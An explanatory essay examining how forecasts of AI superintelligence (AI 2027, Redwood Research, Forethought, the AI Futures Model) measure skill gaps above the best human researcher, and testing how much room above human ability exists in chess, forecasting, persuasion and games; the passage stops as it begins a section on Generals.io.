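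| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of research on AI software | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 (or none, with a 15 percent chance) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
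| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

"Human-only years" are the time the company's human staff would need without AI. The speed-up is how much faster the software improves with AI than without it.

Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his colleagues made the forecast late in the project, when changing the scenario's pace would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced how they spaced the milestones, but they used it mainly to explain reasoning they had already done.

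The third milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, is defined using the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. The AI is twice that gap above the best human researcher. The full definition states this in two ways that don't quite match. It puts the AI "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median, and adds that the difference is twice as large "in log space". If the best researcher is *g* times as good as the median, the AI is 4*g* times as good as the best researcher on the first wording and *g*² times as good on the second. The two agree only if *g* is 4. If *g* is 3.25, they give 13 and 10.6, and if *g* is 6.25, they give 25 and 39. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the second wording in their calculations.

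### Eight answers and a curve

To estimate *g*, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, the median answer was 3.25.

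They use the smaller figure for steps beyond the best human. By then AI has automated the coding, so further progress depends mainly on which experiments the company runs and what it learns from them. They also argue that choosing better experiments can speed up research even if nothing else gets faster. If researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI doesn't shorten that half, much better choices of experiments can still more than double the speed of research.

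The calculation needs two more assumptions. The first is that the value of researchers' work within the company follows a lognormal distribution, so a gap in skill multiplies the value of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this fits the lower half of the staff badly, because companies don't hire people below a certain standard. They also take salaries as evidence that the weakest researcher is closer to the median than the best one is. The second assumption is that each doubling of the total work done to improve AI software multiplies the value of the AI's own work by a fixed factor. Equal gaps in skill then require equal numbers of doublings.

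### From a gap to years of work

Suppose it takes 10 research-years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, where a research-year is the progress that a 2025 workforce would make in a year without AI. Suppose it takes another 5 to reach the level of the best researcher. The total has gone from 10 to 15, so the first gap multiplied it by 1.5. Two more gaps of the same size multiply it by 1.5 twice more:

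15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 18.75

The first gap beyond the best human takes 7.5 research-years and the second takes 11.25, about 19 in total. If the gap from median to best takes 10 research-years instead of 5, the cumulative total doubles with each gap, so two more gaps take 20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 research-years.

This result depends only on how much the first gap added to the total work, and so on the 10 and the 5. The best researcher could be twice or twenty times as good as the median, and the two extra gaps would still take 19 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the 10 a quick estimate, and for the 5 they give an 80 percent range of 1 to 25 years. Replacing the 5 with 1 and 25 in the formula gives about 2 and 394 years, close to their published range of 2.3 to 380. Their central figure of 19 years is therefore compatible with both an easy step and one that human researchers would never complete.

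Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for AI 2027. Their combined median for the same step was 11.5 human-only years, less than the main forecast's 19. But they expected the step to take AI a year of real time, compared with about four months in the main forecast, so they must have expected AI to speed up the research much less.

### From a gap to a speed-up

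The size of the gap does matter for the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman AI researcher would make software research 25 times as fast. A superintelligent one is two gaps further up, and each gap is worth a factor of 3.25:

25 × 3.25² = 264

They round 3.25² down to 10, which gives 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 25 by choosing among three methods. The first lists all the ways such an AI could help and multiplies their effects. It gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The second starts with employees who work 30 times as fast, but cuts the speed-up to 7 because computing power doesn't grow with them. It then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 because every worker is as good as the best, and roughly halves the result because identical workers share blind spots, which gives 26. The third starts with a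 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who expected overall progress to be about 5 times as fast with many fast copies of each person. Doubling this to get the effect on software, and multiplying by the same 2.5, gives about 24.

The close agreement between the last two methods surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it arises partly because both methods use 2.5, the square root of the 6.25 from their own survey.

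Work that would take humans alone 19 years would take about nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. If the speed-up rises smoothly from 25 to 250 times as the work proceeds, the whole step takes about 0.3 years, which is the published median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the last step, to superintelligence at every cognitive task, is about one and a half times as large as the previous one, or roughly three median-to-best gaps. Putting their central figures into the formula gives about 80 human-only years. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 95 years and an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million, though they think the upper end is probably too high.

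### Greenblatt's two versions

Another approach estimates how much skill comes from more effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, considers the first year after AI has fully automated research at an AI company. Greenblatt's median guess is that better software alone would increase effective compute a million-fold in that year. He assumes that a developer uses each tenfold increase to run three times as many copies of the AI at 1.25 times the speed, and to improve its quality.

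Greenblatt measures the quality in two ways. In the rank version, each tenfold increase improves the AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, so it might go from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. Once it is the best, a further 20-fold improvement makes it as good as the best engineer on 20 Earths. In the standard deviation (SD) version, each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 SDs on a bell curve of people in the profession, though he says he really means "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

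The two versions give similar results within the human range but diverge above it. A million-fold increase improves the AI's rank about 100 million-fold, and Greenblatt expects the AI to start a little below the best human in most fields, so it ends up as good as the best person on a million Earths. In a profession of 2 million people, that person would be about 7.1 SDs above the median, roughly 2 SDs above the best person on our Earth. The SD version adds 7.2 SDs, which puts the same AI about 6 SDs above the best person on our Earth, so the choice of unit alone makes the AI's lead nearly three times as large.

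Greenblatt prefers the SD version to the rank version. He thinks the best Go program a developer could make today would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths, which the rank version has trouble explaining. He expects the SD version to predict progress that is too fast near the top of the human range, where crossings have historically been slower, and the rank version to predict progress that is too slow above that range.

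He bases the 1.2 figure on several sources. GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 SDs above GPT-3.5 on law school, graduate school and other exams, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about 1 SD on a programming contest and on a mathematics contest, with perhaps ten times the compute at each step.

Two other comparisons give larger numbers. During training, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from roughly that of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best, while its training increased less than threefold. That implies about 4 SDs for each tenfold increase in training, though Greenblatt notes that programs crossed this range more slowly. For brain size, he starts from the finding that a brain one SD larger than average, about 12 percent by volume, goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. A brain ten times as large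 would be 20 SDs larger, which gives 6 SDs of IQ. He lowers this to between 3 and 5 under other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to compute, and gives the estimate little weight. It extrapolates a weak correlation among people with ordinary brains to a brain size no human has had.

The exam figures also mix populations. People who take a graduate school exam don't belong to a single profession, and the SD among them differs from the SD among AI researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges this problem with his approach but thinks other errors matter more.

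### Forethought's conversion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, express Greenblatt's estimate in multiples of the gap between the median and the best human expert. They assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap from there to the best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank, or three powers of ten. Greenblatt's rank version gives an improvement of eight powers of ten for a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is 8/3, or about 2.7, of these gaps. Davidson and Houlden conclude that the resulting AI researchers would be about three times as far above the best human expert as that expert is above the median one.

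Davidson and Houlden also convert AI 2027's milestone into years of ordinary progress. A superintelligent AI researcher, at two gaps above the best human, is a million-fold better in rank. They start from an AI that matches the company's average employee, whom they place 100-fold below the best expert, so the total improvement is 100 million-fold. By Greenblatt's estimate, that takes a million-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals six years of progress at the recent rate. AI 2027's median forecast has it happening in eight months. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives a very roughly 20 percent chance of faster progress than that median. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60 percent.

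Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post, and Davidson and Houlden forecast nearly the same number of gaps between the median and best employees of an AI company, but Greenblatt's gap is almost twice as large. He puts the median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of a field of 2 million people, and the best few employees 4.5 SDs above it. The gap is therefore 3 SDs, and his 7.2 SDs come to 2.4 gaps, close to Davidson and Houlden's 2.7. But someone 1.5 SDs above the median of that field ranks about 134,000th, whereas Davidson and Houlden place the median employee 1,000th. On a bell curve of the same field, the 1,000th-best person is only about 1.6 SDs below the best.

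Greenblatt also suggests a way to measure the gap instead of guessing its size. Once AI has fully automated research, one could look back at how long AI took to go from the level of the company's median employee to that of its best few. If that took two years at the usual pace of progress, and the next year brought five years' worth, AI would climb 2.5 more gaps. The forecast would be lower if AI research had already sped up during the crossing. In his example, a crossing that takes one year at three times the usual pace counts as three years, so five years' worth of progress brings only 1.7 gaps. This is the most careful use of the gap as a unit, because it measures the gap in AI progress and not in people's opinions. Nobody can use it yet, because the crossing has to happen first.

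### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the original calculation with a larger model that lets the company's computing power grow and treats coding and research taste separately. A superintelligent AI researcher is still defined as two gaps above the company's best human researcher, but the definition now includes a way to measure a gap. Forecasters imagine a pool of researchers from as many parallel Earths as necessary, find the share the AI outperforms, and convert that share to SDs above the median of a bell curve. The AI reaches the milestone when it is twice as many SDs above the best human as the best human is above the median.

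The model converts SDs into output by assuming that research taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. If that person represents the best in the company, the superintelligent researcher is two more gaps of that size above them, or 9.3 SDs above the median. Its taste is then 3.7² (about 14) times as good as the best human's and 3.7³ (about 51) times as good as the median researcher's.

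The gap now also affects the pace of progress, which it barely did in AI 2027. The developers consider a case where AI has fully automated research and only its taste improves. Better taste makes software improve faster, and better software gives the AI better taste, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the model's median case, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by about 0.25 doublings, while each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one about 0.32 doublings harder. Difficulty therefore grows faster than taste, and each doubling of the speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last.

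In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before. At that rate, if the first doubling takes a month, ten take a little over three months. If each instead takes 20 percent longer than the last, ten take 26 months. The developers attribute most of the difference to their new estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, which they based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. They remain very uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of their simulations, and in 17 percent the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027. A correction in January 2026 made the new model's median takeoff slightly slower still.

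The table puts the four versions side by side. The last column uses each forecaster's own rates.

| Forecast | One median-to-best gap | What two gaps above the best human require |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 3.25-fold in research speed, from taste | 19 human-only years |
| Redwood Research, SD version | 3 SDs | about 100,000 times the effective compute |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1,000-fold in rank | about 30,000 times the effective compute |
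| AI Futures Project | 3.1 SDs, or 3.7-fold in taste | about 40,000 times the effective compute |

The last three equal four to five years of growth at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Davidson and Houlden took their rate from Greenblatt, and all of them assume that AI will keep improving above the human range as fast as it did within it.

### Opinions as data

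The only estimates of actual gaps between researchers come from asking people. Eight friends of the forecasters are a very small sample, and people who discuss AI with forecasters may share their views. None of the respondents had worked at a company staffed entirely by copies of its best researcher, so they had to imagine the answer.

The estimates behind the 25-fold speed-up depended heavily on how the question was asked. In the survey of five employees, overall estimates averaged about 5, but separate estimates for each source of the speed-up multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own list multiplied to 417, while more direct questions gave 24 and 26. If the answers about taste had a similar error, the true ratio could easily be half or twice 3.25.

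In AI 2027, the ratio between the best researcher's taste and the median's has little effect on how long the step takes. If the best researcher's taste were only twice as good as the median's and nothing else changed, the speed-up at the third milestone would be 100 instead of 250, and the step would take about five months instead of under four. If the ratio were 5, the step would take just under three months. The estimate that humans alone would need 19 years matters far more, because replacing it with the 60 years from the less favourable case triples the time.

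In the AI Futures Model, the ratio determines whether better taste alone can drive an accelerating takeoff. In the median case the ratio is 3.7, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ratio were about 5.3 and the other settings stayed the same, taste would grow as fast as difficulty, and above that each doubling would come faster than the last. The difference between 3.7 and 5.3 is well within the error of a small survey.

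In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a notice that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also cite the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that companies see large differences between researchers. This is reasonable support for a gap of some size, but pay also reflects competition, and a firm may pay a great deal for a small advantage over its rivals.

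Direct tests of taste would be better evidence. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, an early research update, notes that many benchmarks test engineering skill and few test anything else researchers do. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model sees two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. Its best model, Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for a coin toss.

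Such a test can show that a model's judgement is worse than the researchers' or about as good, but it can't measure a step above them. A model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it. To measure judgement better than the best human's, someone would have to run the experiments each side chose and compare what they learned from each set.

### Beyond anyone who has lived

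The forecasts use SDs to measure skill levels that no human has reached. If skill followed the bell curve that far, about one researcher in 140 billion billion would be 9.3 SDs above the median. Redwood Research's post puts the limit of human variation at about 7 to 9 SDs, because a human brain can only be so large and so well made. If so, drawing researchers from any number of imagined parallel Earths could never produce one as skilled as a superintelligent AI researcher.

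Greenblatt treats the Earths as only an aid to the imagination. On his view, people differ because of some underlying factor that follows a bell curve, and more effective compute keeps increasing that factor after human biology has reached its limit. This idea is coherent and works well for skills with a natural unit. If typists average 50 words a minute with an SD of 15, a machine 9 SDs above the average types 185 words a minute, which anyone can check with a watch. But research taste has no natural unit and can be measured only by the results it produces. The forecasters need to find out whether those results keep growing by the same factor per SD.

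There is a little evidence that, within the human range, each SD of skill multiplies research taste by the same factor, as a lognormal distribution requires. A survey of 12 people for the AI Futures Model compared how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with how much it rises between the median and the best. A constant factor would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.01 if the answers described a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they described 100. This supports the lognormal curve up to the best human, but it is not evidence about the next 6 SDs. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that human researchers show no sign of approaching a ceiling. Greenblatt is less confident and thinks it plausible that returns diminish sharply only a little above the human range.

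### Research speed as a measure of ability

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the gap in terms of skill, leaving out the effect of limited computing power. But their survey asked how much faster research would go, and limited computing power can slow a company's research however good its staff are. The answers therefore probably understate the difference in skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that talking about labour directly would give much the same picture, but they did not test this.

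Even a correct measure of research speed can be misleading about ability. If Shockley was right that a researcher's chances of clearing eight hurdles multiply, someone who produces 3.25 times as much as the median needs to be only 16 percent better at each hurdle. An AI two gaps of that size above the best researcher would have to be about 34 percent better at each hurdle. That may be impossible, because a chance can't exceed 100 percent. If the best researchers already clear each hurdle 80 percent of the time, even a perfect researcher would produce only about six times as much per attempt as they do, not the roughly ten times that two gaps require.

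Supporters of the unit reply that taste affects how many attempts a project needs. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that taste translates fairly directly into research speed, because it determines how much experimentation a given amount of progress takes. With enough taste, a researcher could infer the next design from experiments that others had already run. If so, Shockley's hurdles are the wrong model for taste, because no fixed chance of success per experiment limits the gain. This argument is weaker when earlier experiments have collected less of the necessary data.

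### Which people, and which field?

The median-to-best gap depends on how many people a company employs. If researchers' skill is lognormally distributed, the best of 1,000 stands about 3.1 SDs above the median in log skill, and the best of 100 about 2.3. On the AI Futures Model's figures, the best is 3.7 times as good as the median in the larger company and about 2.7 times as good in the smaller one. Two more gaps would mean an AI 14 times as good as the best human in the larger company but 7 times in the smaller, so a company could move the milestone further away by hiring.

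The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence at all cognitive tasks by measuring from the level the median person would reach if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained professionally for the job. This gives every occupation the same population, but it means comparing AI with people who don't exist. For the superintelligent researcher, the project still used the company's own staff as the comparison group.

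The step from AI research to everything else is the least supported part of the calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that once an AI is two gaps above the best human at AI research, extending this to all cognitive tasks takes further progress about half as large as the step that got it there. They reason that an AI so good at research would transfer many of its skills to other fields, especially if developers trained it in settings designed to teach general skills. Greenblatt similarly assumes that an AI ranking about 10th among human researchers in its own field would rank about 100th in similar professions after a period of adaptation. Neither estimate rests on data about how skills spread between fields. If AI is a strange intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, the spread could be very uneven. Medicine and diplomacy may also require information that only patients and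 governments can provide.

The gap between the median professional and the best human varies from one field to another. AI 2027 places superintelligence two such gaps above the best human. In noughts and crosses, careful players always draw, so the gap is zero and a machine that never loses is already superintelligent at the game by this definition. In chess, if the minimum grandmaster rating of 2,500 stands for the median professional, Carlsen's record is 382 points higher. Adding two more gaps gives 3,646, just below Stockfish 18's rating on Computer Chess Index in very long games. Allowing for doubts about comparing engines with people, chess engines have roughly reached the level that AI 2027 calls superintelligence.

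## In which activities is there much room above the best human?

In chess there is room for a few steps in skill above the best human, and in noughts and crosses there is none. Nobody knows how much room there is in research, politics or persuasion. For a long time people could argue only from general principles, but researchers have recently tested AI against some of the best human forecasters, debaters and players of a game with hidden information.

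### Lindy's law and a million Earths

Kokotajlo and Lifland make the boldest claim, that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better at choosing experiments than the best human researcher. They estimated from a survey that the best researcher is 3.25 times as good at this as the median researcher, so a 1,000-fold improvement equals nearly six of those gaps multiplied together. They see no sign of a ceiling among human researchers and no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of general intelligence.

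To guess where the limit of human ability lies, Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to keep lasting. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, should stand for millennia more. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative. They are confident only that the best person measured so far is probably not at the limit.

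The analogy is loose. Lindy's law makes sense for pyramids because we have no reason to think we are seeing one near the end of its life. We have no similar grounds for judging how close the best living researcher is to the limit. The rule also depends on who counts as a peer. If Magnus Carlsen's peers are players who just qualify as grandmasters, at 2,500, the rule puts the ceiling for chess at 3,264. Engines have already passed that, but Kokotajlo and Lifland meant the rule for humans and expect machines to go further. If his peers are average club players, at 1,500, the rule puts the ceiling at 4,264. This is a bigger problem, because it is above the range of 3,500 to 4,000 that Kenneth Regan considers reasonable for perfect play, which not even a machine can beat.

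They also suggest that if there were 1,000 Earths, or a million, someone on one of them would have substantially better research taste than anyone alive today, perhaps about ten times better. That person would need a tenth of the resources for experiments to make the same progress.

If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations (SDs) above the average. The best person from 1,000 Earths would be about 7.3 SDs above it, and the best from a million Earths about 8.2. Multiplying the population by a million therefore adds less than 2 SDs.

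How much output those SDs add depends on how quickly output rises among the very best people, which statisticians call the shape of the upper tail. The table compares three shapes, all based on the assumption that the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.25 times as good as the median, which is the survey's answer applied to a company of that size.

| Shape of the upper tail | Best of 1,000 Earths, compared with our best | Best of a million Earths, compared with our best |
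|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Lognormal | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Power law | 3.7 times | 14 times |

With the lognormal, each standard deviation multiplies output by about 1.46. With the power law, about 39 times fewer people exceed a level each time it doubles, so the best person in a population 1,000 times larger reaches a level 3.7 times as high. With the exponential tail, each tenfold increase in population adds only a fixed amount to the highest level. All three curves give the same median and the same value for the best of the 1,000 researchers, but their estimates for a million Earths differ almost ninefold.

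Only the power law gives a figure near ten. For 1,000 Earths to be enough, its tail would have to be even heavier, with the best of 1,000 researchers about eight times as good as the median. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley found that an exponential tail fitted 75 percent of their samples of job performance, which counts against such a heavy tail. A better argument for the claim is that AI companies don't hire people at random. If a company employed the best 1,000 people in the world, its median researcher would be 5.3 SDs above the average person and only about 1 SD below the best. Each SD would multiply output by about 3.1, and even the lognormal would give 3 times for 1,000 Earths and 8 times for a million. Real companies are somewhere between this and a random sample, so "about ten times" is a plausible guess for a million Earths and a high one for 1,000.

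Human biology may also limit the range more tightly than the curve does. Redwood Research's post put the limit of human variation at about 7 to 9 SDs. If it is 7, no number of extra Earths would produce anyone more than 0.7 SDs above our best. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't think this would limit machines, because developers can also vary the brain's size, its structure and how it learns.

### Why progress might not stop at the human level

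Two papers from Google DeepMind argue that there is no known barrier that would stop AI at the human level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list "no human ceiling" first among their background assumptions. They see no fundamental obstacle that would limit systems built with current methods to human ability. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and, they write, understands them far better than any human. They add that machines with only human abilities could achieve things people can't, because developers could run them in much larger numbers and at much higher speed.

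Shah and colleagues use this as a planning assumption. If AI may surpass its supervisors, developers can't rely on human supervisors alone and should prepare to use AI to help check AI. The lack of a known obstacle is a good reason to prepare, but we can't infer from it how much room there is above the best human.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Computers can take in several books in seconds, and developers can copy a system together with everything it has learned. These advantages grow with computing power, while human brains stay as they are. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be 10 billion times larger in a decade, enough to run more copies of each of today's systems than there are people on Earth.

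Their definition of superintelligence also uses groups as its standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. They chose 2010 because experts with unlimited access to later technology could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work, which the machine has to outdo in about a year.

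This is a very different standard from AI 2027's two median-to-best gaps above the best individual. A developer might meet much of it by running enough copies of a system no better than a good expert. If only one copy can run, a system with far better judgement than any person might still fail to meet it when the problem needs 200,000 person-years of routine work.

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that apply to any intelligence. Information can't travel faster than light, and each calculation needs some energy. Experiments on living things or economies take time if nobody can simulate them accurately. Measurements have finite precision, some problems need more computation than anyone could carry out, and no procedure can answer some mathematical questions. They admit that these limits don't settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

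### Chance, chaos and solved games

The best-known argument that there is little room above the best humans comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think that chess is unusual, and that human limitations are severe enough for AI to leave people far behind in only a few real tasks. In many other activities, they argue, much of the error comes from chance in the events themselves and can't be removed, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters worked in teams with simple tools.

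Some error in forecasting is irreducible. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 90 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 90 percent and scores 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the other time, for an average of 0.09. Someone who says 80 percent averages 0.10, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent scores 0.25. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average below 0.09 on such questions.

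*Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters against a prediction market, calls the possible gain over a market with accurate probabilities "intrinsically small", about 0.01 to 0.03. It cites 2024 results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, on which the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.096 (lower is better). That gap is about as large as the possible gain over the market, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

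A small gain in score can still be worth a lot of money. If the market price is 80 cents for a bet that pays one dollar when the event above happens, a forecaster who knows the true chance is 90 percent earns 12.5 percent per bet on average, before fees. Their Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's.

Chaos can limit prediction even where nothing happens by chance, because small measurement errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A machine with measurements ten times as precise could then forecast about a week further ahead, and one with measurements 1,000 times as precise about 20 days further. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks, however good the measurements are.

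Solved games have a ceiling that nobody can exceed. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program Chinook can no longer lose, but it can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the champion who drew six games with an earlier version in 1994, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. Even a perfect program would have drawn nearly every game against him.

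Error is irreducible only for a given amount of information, which weakens the argument from irreducible error. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that an AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take the writer a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. Most human forecasters would have had to guess what those files contained. Collecting more information raises the ceiling on accuracy that Narayanan and Kapoor describe only if the extra information bears on the outcome, and for some events nobody has such information yet.

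### AI against the best forecasters

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI system, had already claimed results indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that the data can't show a difference between AI and superforecasters.

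Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future calls such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison: a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still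 beat every bot.

So far, AI has no measurable lead over the best forecasters. This only weakly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the bots caught up within about a year, and a system that is still improving would also match the best humans before passing them. If the bots stayed level for years while the models behind them kept improving, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling.

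Trading profits suggest that some headroom remains. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and the top results among so many traders partly reflect luck. The company FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the tournament, made 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September.

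In forecasting, the type of question matters too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The experts it consulted thought that AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody knows how much room there is above the best humans on those questions.

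Forecasting skill can also be measured by how far ahead a person can predict with a given accuracy. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a fivefold difference in time, though the difference in Brier scores looks small. A machine that scored only 0.02 better than the best people might likewise be as accurate about next year as they are about next month.

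### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has a clear lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each group of humans raised agreement, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much more the AI raised it.

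| Human persuaders | Added agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead over them (4.6 points) was larger than their lead over members of the public (3.6 points). None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

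The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from its speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it tied with the coached debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and their accuracy made little difference.

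On this evidence, the AI is little or no more persuasive per message than the best debaters, but it can say much more. Its lead would probably be smaller in a spoken conversation, where people talk much faster than they type and listeners can't skim, though nobody tested that here. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

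The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a professional canvasser whose company had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. We can describe the gap as about 15 pence or as a more than threefold difference.

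Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These results count against the idea that skilled persuaders are already near the limit. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a small bonus costs the giver money, but someone who cares about children in need may be glad to do it. An experiment on handing over savings or passwords would test the prediction more directly, but researchers could hardly run it ethically with real losses.

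### A game with hidden information

In most of the games discussed so far, both players see everything. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only the squares near their own territory, and both move at once, every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent entirely on games against itself and let it play on the public ranking for two months.

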